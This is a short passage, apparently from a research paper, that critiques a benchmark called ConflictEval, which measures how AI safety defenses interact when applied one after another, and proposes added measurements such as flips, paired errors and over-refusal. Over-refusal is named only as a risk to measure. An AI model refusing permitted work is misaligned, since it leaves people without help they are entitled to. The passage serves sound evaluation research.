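| Flips on single prompts | No | No | No | – |

ConflictEval comes closest to such a benchmark, and filling several of its gaps would take little work. Meng and colleagues could use their published scores to calculate how much less effective each defense is when applied after another. If they kept the individual answers, they could also count flips and compute paired errors without new training. Measuring over-refusal would require running one more set of prompts on the existing checkpoints, as would measuring the third risk, which the published tables omit for each pair. Only the repeated runs, the longer sequences, the same-risk pairs and the two baselines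 need new training.
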